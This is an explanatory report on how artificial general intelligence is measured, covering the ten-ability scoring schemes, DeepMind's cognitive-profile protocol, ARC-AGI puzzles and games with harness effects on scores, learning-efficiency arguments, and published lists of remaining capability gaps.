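GPT-4 scored zero on four broad abilities. GPT-5 scored zero on only one, long-term memory storage, which the test measures with questions such as what a film shown last weekend was about. Among the narrower skills, both models scored zero on avoiding made-up facts, which is worth 4 of the 10 points for retrieval, and GPT-5 scored zero on visual reasoning. Ten of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, which the 2023 version of GPT-4 lacked.

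Hendrycks and colleagues describe each task in their scheme, give examples and let graders use the best tests available at the time instead of a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the exam, but it also means two graders can reach different totals.

In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, so the published scores are well out of date. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned a set of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The best models probably no longer deserve a zero for adaptation.

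Khoja, who co-wrote the scheme, estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% on it by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). The 95% threshold matters because a system that reaches it must have at least half marks in every ability, whereas a system scoring 90% could have a zero in one ability.

### Averages and weakest links

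Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. Its average score is 90%, but the product of its ten scores is zero.

Averaging lets strong abilities make up for weak ones, so a high total can hide a complete failure in one ability, even when each is limited to 10 points. Multiplying the scores treats every ability as necessary, because a zero in any one makes the total zero. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a 90% score but no long-term memory storage would be severely limited by a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

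Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and replaces the average. The starting point is a family of means with an adjustable strictness p:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + ... + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores. At p = 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product. At p = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's overall score is the average of M(p) over every p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 58% on the ordinary average, 16% on the geometric mean, 0% on the harmonic mean and 24% overall. Fourati's 58% is slightly higher than the published total. GPT-4 falls from 27% on the ordinary average to 7% overall.

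A geometric mean that includes a zero is normally zero, but Fourati gets 16% because he replaces every zero with one millionth. With that floor, the system with nine perfect scores and a zero gets a geometric mean of 25%. With a floor of one billionth, it would get 13%. If the system had 1% of the missing ability, it would get 63%, while its ordinary average would only rise from 90% to 90.1%. Strict scores therefore depend heavily on small differences between very low results, which tests usually measure poorly.

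Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic because it is close to the scores of about 10% and 18% that two versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support because the percentages come from different tests with no common scale, and one could find other tests on which GPT-5 scored about 58%.

Human cases also count against strictly multiplying the scores. A deaf lawyer would score close to zero for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that she had no general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues similarly allow that machines may not need every kind of perception to behave intelligently. Lasting memory is different, because almost any long project depends on it. Whether a zero rules out general intelligence depends on which ability is missing and whether the system can work around it, so the ten separate scores are more useful than either total.

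### Ten faculties and a human sample

In Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework, Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (planning, self-restraint and switching strategies). Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They don't calculate a total across the faculties.

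This list only partly overlaps with the one from Hendrycks and colleagues. Theirs has separate entries for speed and mathematics, which this list does not, but none for attention or metacognition, which are separate faculties here. Both groups drew on decades of research into human thinking and ended up with ten items, but the boundaries between items are partly a matter of convenience.

The protocol has three steps:

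1. Test the system on a broad range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, isolate one faculty at a time, and vary in format and difficulty.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, representative sample of adults, with the same instructions and the same tools.
3. Work out what percentage of the people the system beats on each faculty, and how uncertain each result is, since a model may answer the same question differently each time.

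The result is a "cognitive profile". A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample on each, while one below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real work. This standard depends on the weakest faculty, but it is milder than multiplying the scores, because one low score doesn't cancel out the others. Burnell and colleagues would want to further scrutinize even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, since no sample captures the full range of human ability.

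The paper profiles three hypothetical systems and no real ones, mainly because many of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that there are large gaps in the tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and that many of the good tests for other faculties are public. To fill the gaps, they announced a competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, with $200,000 in prizes for tests of those four faculties and of executive functions.

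In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models a 524-question test, part of which was developed for the competition. After most answers, the model had to choose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. Its metacognition score was the rate at which it withdrew wrong answers minus the rate at which it withdrew right ones, so a model that kept everything scored zero. The metacognition ranking was roughly the reverse of the accuracy ranking. Z.ai's GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy and ninth for metacognition, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for metacognition. DeepSeek's R1, which Cacioli left out of the rankings, answered every question correctly in four of the areas but still withdrew more than 90% of its answers.

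If this result holds up, ordinary accuracy tests miss something very important to anyone relying on a model, but the evidence is thin. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first for metacognition with an average of 39 points over five areas, raised by a score of 93 in executive functions. It got about 98% of the 88 questions in that area right, so that score depends on two wrong answers. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, also doesn't fit the pattern, because it was near the bottom of both rankings.

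Turn Bench, a set of simple games, won the executive functions track. In one of them, a player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm, and the goal changes partway through. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon describes a game in which Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. The model's reasoning included the phrase "a critical mistake", followed by "I must finish what I started". By contrast, five people tried the more difficult games and found them trivial, but they were not the representative sample that Burnell and colleagues have in mind.

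### Who does the scoring

OpenAI's executives wrote the company's levels and decided where the company stood on them. When Goldman wrote about the levels, OpenAI's board could also declare AGI under the agreement with Microsoft, and a lot of money was at stake. DeepMind's researchers had a milder conflict of interest, since their grid rated Google's chatbot Bard alongside ChatGPT.

A company can also influence the result by choosing the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that a claimant can widen or narrow the set after seeing the results. The problem is that the same party sets the test and decides whether it has passed, although the paper notes that this doesn't make the results false.

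Hendrycks and colleagues address this kind of worry by letting anyone grade the systems. If a company reports 95% and a university team gets 70%, readers can compare their reasons. Burnell and colleagues want private questions and outside auditors, which should prevent cheating better but give readers less to check for themselves. The auditors are essential because Burnell and colleagues worked on the framework at Google DeepMind, which also builds some of the systems being tested.

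### Why human psychology supplies the yardstick

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that psychologists have spent decades developing tests that separate one mental ability from another. This seems like a good basis for choosing what to test, because without a list of mental abilities, developers would tend to test whatever their models were already good at.

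Interpreting the scores is harder. Psychologists built their theory on patterns among people, especially that those who do well on one test tend to do well on others. Machines learn differently and may not show the same pattern. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that on four benchmarks in 2023 and 2024, a single shared factor accounted for 92% of the variation between models. The figure fell to 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. Four benchmarks are a small set, but the drop suggests that a model's score on one test has become a worse guide to its score on another. This gives researchers more reason to test abilities separately, as both ten-part schemes do, and to doubt that a high score means the same for a machine as for a person.

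Burnell and colleagues accept much of this. They call their list a starting point and expect that some human faculties won't matter for machines, while machines will have others that people lack. For example, AI systems can already perceive the world through lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The researchers also deliberately made the framework neutral about how a system produces its answers, so a machine can score well without thinking like a person.

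zxsimon still finds it odd to describe language models as having cognitive abilities at all, and has a more practical worry as well. Decades of studies link people's test scores to their success at work, and there is little of the kind for AI. The human yardstick suits the question of whether a machine matches people, since that question is a comparison with people to begin with. It's much less suited to predicting whether a particular system can run a payroll or manage a warehouse. For that, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the system on the job itself.

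## What does it mean to learn efficiently across many tasks, and can AI do it?

The ten-part schemes mostly measure what a system can do when tested. On the learning-based view, what matters is how quickly it picks up new skills. Chollet, its best-known defender, compares skill to traveling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*.

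### Two formulas for intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the Legg-Hutter score in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system under test and μ is an environment, which can be any task or game that a computer could run and that gives rewards. V(π, μ) is the system's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, and Σ adds up the results for all environments. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a task with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth.

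This formula gives the most weight to breadth. It favors fast learning only indirectly, because a slow learner misses out on rewards while it is still working out the rules. It doesn't penalize built-in knowledge, so a machine that came with the answers to every simple task would score at least as well as one that had to discover them.

Chollet's 2019 formula does include a charge for built-in knowledge, and another for practice. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

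intelligence = average over tasks of [ w × θ × Σ p × GD / (P + E) ]

- w is how much the evaluator values the task, and θ is the level of skill the system has to reach.
- p is the probability of a particular course of practice, and Σ adds up the results for all the courses that lead to that skill.
- GD, generalization difficulty, is the share of the solution that the system could not have got from its practice examples. It runs from 0 to 1.
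- P, for priors, is how much information about the solution the system had before it started.
- E, for experience, is how much relevant information it received during practice.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a generalization difficulty (GD) of 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge (P) of 0.1. Each system's score is GD divided by the sum of P and experience (E). If the first system needs an E of 0.4, it scores 0.5/0.5, or 1. If the second needs an E of 4.9, it scores 0.5/5, or 0.1, so it counts as one-tenth as intelligent on this task. A chess program built with its engineers' strategies has a large P, which lowers its score. A student who has practiced the exact exam questions scores zero because GD is zero.

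Nobody can calculate either score exactly for a real system, because both depend on finding the shortest possible program, which no general method can do. Chollet's weights are also a matter of judgment. As a practical substitute, he created a test whose problems need very little prior knowledge and come with hardly any practice.

### From puzzles to games

Chollet released this test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, each grid up to 30 by 30 cells. A single rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for instance by filling each closed shape with yellow. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that a shape can be symmetrical. The designers intend every version of the test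 to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of these puzzles by brute-force search, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that most approaches stayed below that level until 2024. Then contestants began to retrain their models on each puzzle's few examples before the models answered, which raised the best contest score to 53.5%. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 76%.

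ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its rules combine several steps. A puzzle takes a person about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for ARC-AGI-1. The team that won the 2025 contest solved 24% of the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25%, using a system that runs without internet access.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run these tests, released it in March 2026. On each turn the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors, and can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no rules and no description of the goal (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). A model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should try to win, and how to submit a move. The designers also left out letters,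 numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them and still be less than half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games private. These are harder than the public games and deliberately different from them.

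### How people set the baseline

ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public at a center in San Francisco, according to its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. Most games had about ten players, who each got one attempt during a 90-minute session. Participants earned a flat fee plus $5 for every game they completed, and were not told that the study was related to AI. A game stayed in the set only if at least two people finished it independently.

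ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, which is true of people collectively, but the average individual does much worse. On the 25 public games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, while only 2 of 14 completed another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public set. A model that scores near 100% therefore does much better than a typical member of the public.

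The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it, excluding everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count. It switched to the median after finding that in at least one game, a lucky early choice could set a baseline that later players had no way to match.

### Scoring a level

ARC Prize scores a level by dividing the human baseline by the model's number of actions and squaring the result. If the baseline is 20 actions and a model takes 40, the ratio is one half and the score is 25%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks 50% would be too generous for a model that needed twice as many actions.

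A model that takes 100 actions on the same level scores 4%. This is the lowest possible score for finishing, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number. At the other end, a model that takes 18 actions would score 123%, but the maximum is 115%. (The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%. The paper's own explanation and ARC Prize's announcement of the change both give 115%.)

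Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a model that solves only the first three can get at most 40%. No game can score above 100%, but very efficient play on one level can make up for slightly wasteful play on another, so a model can get a perfect score without matching human efficiency on every level.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can think for an hour, or try out a thousand moves in its reasoning, without losing points. The score measures how much experience of the game a player needs, and ARC Prize reports computing costs separately.

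### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that the next releases from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0.43% and 0.18%, respectively. Scores then rose quickly.

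| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The July figure for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal.

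ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 and its 62.7% run cost $26,098. The test has 55 games, so the cheaper run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran on much cheaper hardware and scored 75.56% on a contest leaderboard, using a free, downloadable model and nine hours on a single graphics card. However, Frieder built that system for the contest, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's.

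In a separate run with the adapter, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. By the test's measure, Astra learned new games faster than most of the people who finished them.

### Why one model gets two scores

In July, OpenAI traced GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

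OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarized old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced one-sixth as much output. The adapter that ARC Prize later used for Astra works in much the same way.

The adapter affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result with the standard harness. Astra presumably had little private reasoning to keep at that setting, so much of the improvement probably came from having a usable record of the game.

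Constantin also criticizes a comparison that spread widely at Astra's launch, which set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score used the adapter, while GPT-5.6 Sol's used the standard harness. With the standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in about two months.

Chollet gave a test for whether the adapter is fair in his response to OpenAI's July results, which The Decoder reports. He said that a harness designed for the benchmark is out of bounds, but that general settings available to every customer are acceptable if testers report them clearly. This distinction is sensible because a custom harness can contain a lot of its designer's intelligence. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got about 99% on the public games from models that score far lower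 without help. Their harness makes the model write each game's rules as a program and test them against what it has seen. Such gains don't always carry over to new games. In early trials described in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, another custom harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game and left it at 0% on another.

The standard harness score is better for comparing companies' models, since they all get the same interface. The adapter score seems better for comparing a model with people, because a person in the San Francisco test center could remember what she had been thinking two moves earlier, while a model in the standard harness could do so only if it had written it down. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to succeed with the standard harness, but it now publishes both results.

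### How Astra played

Astra treated each game as a set of rules to discover and write down. ARC Prize found that the model invented a compact, algebra-like notation to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. In one game, a single line of notes listed, in order, three changes to make to two mechanisms. Other models had done something similar, but Astra's notes were more precise and packed in more information.

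ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness that let it run its own code. In a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, one to predict the patrols, and one to check its predictions against the screen. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize credits these results jointly to the model and its software.

The model's weights did not change. Astra learned each game entirely through its context window and notes, and would have to start again if it lost them.

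Leading models tended either to fail to understand a game or, once they understood it, to play about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff had expected that even a model able to finish the games would need many more actions than a person, because it would explore less sensibly. That remains true of brute-force programs.

### Efficiency in a game and over a lifetime

Astra may need few actions in a new game because it had already received far more training than any person could get in a lifetime. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 12 trillion words. The organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on a child-sized amount of text, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The Llama model was trained on more than 100,000 times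 as many.

In Chollet's formula, all this training belongs in the denominator. It is part of E if we measure from the start of training, but if we measure from the first move of a game, whatever the model already knows that helps it there is part of P. ARC-AGI-3's score leaves out training either way, because it counts only the actions taken within the game. A model could therefore be very efficient in each new game but very inefficient once its training is counted.

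ARC Prize defends the games by arguing that they need only core knowledge, so a model gains nothing from having trained on a lot of text. This is partly right, because the training text doesn't include the rules of a game that nobody outside ARC Prize has seen. But training can also teach general habits that are useful in almost any game, such as trying one control at a time, keeping notes and writing a program to search for a route.

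More targeted practice could also help, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that it did on the two earlier tests. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that a program verifies. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched the numbers in a puzzle to ARC's colors, although nobody had told it what the numbers meant or which test it was taking. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has trained a model on invented games in the same way. ARC Prize made the private games unlike the public ones to reduce this risk, but practice on many kinds of invented games might still help.

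The factor of 100,000 exaggerates the gap in efficiency, though nobody knows by how much. Evolution equipped people to track objects and guess at intentions, and an adult has had decades of practice at both, often including video games. Words are also a small part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have delivered at least as much raw data as the text used to train a large language model. And a model learns more from its training than one person learns from an education, including a working knowledge of law, chemistry and dozens of languages.

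Systems that start with no training give a cleaner comparison, because all their experience comes from the task itself. In 2015 DeepMind's DQN program needed about 38 days of play to learn each Atari video game, while the professional testers it was compared with practiced for about two hours. By 2021 a program called EfficientZero could match human scores on a typical Atari game after two hours of play.

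Small models have also done surprisingly well on the ARC puzzles. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained one from scratch in an hour and a half on only about a thousand puzzles. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test but just 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal mentions that another small model, with 76 million parameters, scored 35.69% on a public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Machines can clearly learn from little data, but the systems that do so are still much narrower than Astra.

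The objection refutes the claim that Astra learns as efficiently as a person in every sense. It does not show that Astra only repeats what it has practiced, because a memorized answer doesn't help in a game with unfamiliar rules. For someone who wants to give a model an unfamiliar office task, efficiency within the task is what matters, since the developer has already paid for the past training.

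Efficiency over a lifetime matters more where experience is scarce or expensive. A developer can generate millions of programming exercises and check the answers automatically, but can't do the same with cases of a rare disease. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that AI will spread first to fields where companies find it worthwhile to collect the data and build ways to check answers. A system that learned as much as a child does from as little text would depend less on that investment.

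### Chollet's forecast and the next test

Chollet had long been among the best-known skeptics of the idea that larger language models would lead to AGI. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shortened his AGI forecast from about ten years to about five because models had begun to adapt to new problems while working on them, instead of only retrieving patterns from training. He had designed ARC-AGI-1 to detect this ability.

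In April 2026, he and his colleagues at ARC Prize wrote in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper that machines able to adapt very efficiently and produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well outside our reach". Astra's results count against the claim about efficient adaptation, at least in games, but they are much weaker evidence about innovation.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games have fixed rules, fixed goals and no element of chance, unlike most of life. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, should arrive in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal, and will cover tasks that require new ideas rather than the application of known ones. Efficiency will be harder to score on that test, because ten members of the public can show how many moves a game takes but may not invent anything in a 90-minute session.

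## Which technical gaps do the published lists name?

ARC Prize is shifting its focus from efficient learning to invention because it thinks models still can't invent. Other researchers have written much longer lists of what AI lacks, some of them years before ChatGPT. The older lists show which complaints have gone away and which remain.

### Two lists from before language models

In October 2009, AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee to agree on a common plan. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) published the outcome as *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. They took their goal from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wanted a system that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do for pay.

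Their map has 14 areas of competence: perception, memory, attention, planning, motivation, reasoning, learning, communication, emotion, social interaction, physical action, building things, handling quantities, and modeling oneself and others. The subheadings are as specific as smell, sympathy, and small-number arithmetic.

To test these abilities, Adams and colleagues described scenarios, each combining a setting with a set of tasks. In one, a system has to learn a wide range of video games, including some its developers have never seen. In others, a system attends a preschool, works through a grade-school reading course, retells a film in words, or joins a high-school class as an on-screen character. The scenario that looks hardest is based on a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. A robot has to enter a stranger's home, find the kitchen and make coffee the way the householder likes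 it. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could learn to do this in most homes with about a week of practice.

The list deliberately leaves the competences unordered, because any fixed sequence would have favored one group's approach. Robotics researchers tended to start with perception and movement and work up to language, while researchers who favored logic did the opposite. The list comes with a rule of thumb for progress, by which a system that did well on tasks covering 25% of the areas would be interesting, 50% would be very substantial progress, and 90% would be almost there.

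Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, began with research on how children learn and asked what the neural networks of the day were missing. Their list is shorter:

- intuitive physics, such as knowing that solid objects continue to exist when out of sight
- intuitive psychology, or knowing that other people have goals and beliefs
- causal models, which explain why things happen instead of only predicting them
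- compositionality, the ability to build new ideas out of familiar parts
- learning to learn, which means using past learning to speed up new learning
- the ability to put all this to use in a fraction of a second

The paper's main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player hops between moving ice floes to build an igloo before freezing to death. After 38 days of practice, DeepMind's DQN program scored less than a tenth of what a professional tester did. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play on YouTube, and each beat the professional's average within 20 minutes of practice.

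Lake and colleagues were just as interested in what happens when the goal changes. A person who knows Frostbite can immediately try for the lowest possible score, or beat a friend by only a few points to spare them embarrassment. DQN would have needed retraining for each new goal. One reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because a human player brings years of experience and DQN started with none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that people succeed because they never start from scratch.

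### Three lists from the language-model era

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, May 2026), an independent monograph, lists seven problems that researchers would have to substantially solve before anyone could credibly claim AGI: learning from limited data, coping with unfamiliar situations, combining known concepts in new ways, learning new things without forgetting old ones, knowing what one knows, working out what somebody wants from a vague instruction, and adapting without human help.

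In August Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) published *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, a survey that sorts the problems into five groups of three:

- keeping track of things over time: lasting memory, revising beliefs, and holding commitments that the model hasn't written down
- pursuing goals: setting them, planning for them and sticking to them
- self-monitoring: spotting errors, judging confidence and declining to answer
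- dealing with the environment: modeling it, using tools and learning from feedback
- adapting: changing behavior, learning continually and updating facts safely

Akinrele and colleagues tested no models themselves. They collected the limitations that came up repeatedly in other people's research.

Demis Hassabis, the CEO of Google DeepMind, has repeatedly discussed what AI systems still need to reach AGI. In a January 2025 interview quoted in the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, he named reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning, which means breaking an action into smaller actions that break down further. He also wanted systems to invent scientific hypotheses. According to the post, he mentioned world models, a system's internal picture of how the world works, on a later podcast.

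In February 2026, Demis Hassabis told an audience in India that today's systems lacked "true creativity", continual learning, long-term planning and consistency, according to the Indian Institute of Science's transcript, *FIRESIDE CHAT* (2026). He repeated most of this at a summit in New Delhi, as dig.watch's *DeepMind chief outlines limits of current AGI systems* reports. In an April interview, Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis*, he listed continual learning, long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and consistency. His earlier "reasoning" had become "long-term reasoning", presumably because models had improved so much at short-term reasoning.

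Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence comes close to having a list with one item, learning as well as a person does.

### Where the lists overlap

In the table, "yes" means that the gap is a separate item on a list, and "part" means that it comes up within a broader item. The last column describes the state of each gap in late 2026 and gives one result.

| Gap | Adams and colleagues (2012) | Lake and colleagues (2016) | Kriuk (May 2026) | Akinrele and colleagues (August 2026) | Hassabis (2025–26) | State in late 2026 |
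|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar situations | yes | yes | yes | part | part | Narrowed: GPT-6 Astra mastered unseen games (September 2026) |
| Lasting memory and learning | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | Open: Astra's weights stayed fixed as it played (September 2026) |
| Long-term planning and keeping to a goal | yes | part | – | yes | yes | Narrowed: Astra finished games of six or more levels (September 2026) |
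| A model of physics and cause | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | Narrowed: worlds generated by Google DeepMind's Genie 3 held together for a minute (February 2026) |
| Knowing one's own limits | yes | part | yes | yes | – | Open: weak results in Cacioli's test of 20 models (2026) |
| Combining known concepts | part | yes | yes | part | – | Narrowed: 91% on ARC-AGI-2's multi-step puzzles (2026 contest) |
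| Understanding what others think and want | yes | yes | yes | – | – | Narrowed: GPT-5 got full marks on other people's beliefs (2025) |
| Learning from little data | part | yes | yes | – | – | Narrowed: Astra needed fewer moves than people in new games (September 2026) |
| Adapting without human help | yes | – | yes | yes | – | Open: Astra gained 37 points from software that people had improved (September 2026) |
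| Inventing ideas | yes | – | – | – | yes | Narrowed: Astra helped solve open mathematics problems (September 2026) |
| Setting one's own goals | yes | – | – | yes | – | Open: Akinrele and colleagues found only methods tied to particular domains (August 2026) |

Only the first gap appears on all five lists. Lasting memory, planning, self-knowledge, combining concepts and a model of the world each appear on four. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the lists were independent, because the two older groups both drew on child development research and the newer writers were all looking at the same kind of model.

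Some items appear on only one list. Nobody after Adams and colleagues lists smell, touch or sympathy. Only Lake and colleagues stress reacting in a fraction of a second, and only Akinrele and colleagues count knowing when to use a search engine or other software tool as a gap.

"Narrowed" covers very different amounts of progress. Helping to solve open problems in mathematics is impressive, but people had posed those problems. Hassabis would instead like to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. He also wants a system that could invent Go if someone asked for a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn and lifetimes to master. In April he conceded that today's systems might already manage this if a creative enough person used them, in which case nothing would be missing from the models.

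Companies may deliberately leave the last gap in the table open. Altman and Pachocki want people to keep deciding what is worth doing, and Suleyman wants limits on autonomy, so neither of their companies has an obvious reason to build a system that chooses its own goals.

### Unfamiliar situations

Developers train a model on one set of examples, and customers then use it on another. Kriuk distinguishes four ways in which the two can differ. With a model that reads chest X-rays, for example, a hospital may buy a new scanner that makes the same diseases look different. An epidemic may make pneumonia much more common than it was in the training data. Doctors may change the criteria for a diagnosis, which makes some of the old correct answers wrong. Somebody may also alter an image deliberately to fool the model. In each case, Kriuk argues, a person has to notice the problem and fix the model.

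ARC-AGI-3 is harder than any of these in one respect, because the whole task is new. Kriuk wrote in May that models "degrade unpredictably" outside their training. Astra's near-perfect run with the adapter in September is the best evidence so far that a model can infer rules it has not seen before.

But the games' rules and goals are fixed, so a player who has worked out a game can keep relying on what it learned. Real situations often change midway, like the diagnostic criteria in the hospital. In Turn Bench's farming game, the goal does change partway through, and Claude Haiku persisted with a farm that had become useless. Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so larger ones may well do better.

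Hassabis's complaint about consistency is that systems can reach gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems and still fail at fairly simple ones if the wording is unusual. He calls this "jagged intelligence". The forum post about his list gives an everyday example. The writer had lost a pair of wireless earphones and asked GPT-5.2 whether they could play a sound while shut in their case. The model correctly said no, but then suggested opening the case and taking one out, which the writer couldn't do without first finding the case.

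One silly answer from a model that OpenAI has since replaced proves little about today's best systems. Where jaggedness persists, though, it is a practical problem because it makes failures hard to predict. An employer can safely assume that a job applicant who can do university mathematics can also add up a bill. The employer can't assume the same of a jagged model, and has to test it on the easy tasks as well.

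### Reliability over long tasks

If an agent gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is about 37% (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%. An error rate too low to notice in a short conversation can therefore make an agent likely to fail at long tasks.

Most mistakes aren't fatal, because a competent worker notices and fixes them. If the agent with 99% accuracy fixed nine out of ten of its own errors, only one step in a thousand would go permanently wrong, and its chance of finishing would also be about 90%. Recovering from errors can therefore help as much as making fewer of them.

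Akinrele and colleagues describe two common ways agents fail at long tasks. In goal drift, an agent strays further from its objective as the interaction gets longer. In the other, an agent starts with a plausible plan but can't keep it consistent or adjust it when conditions change. They add that methods for making plans more adaptable often use much more computing power.

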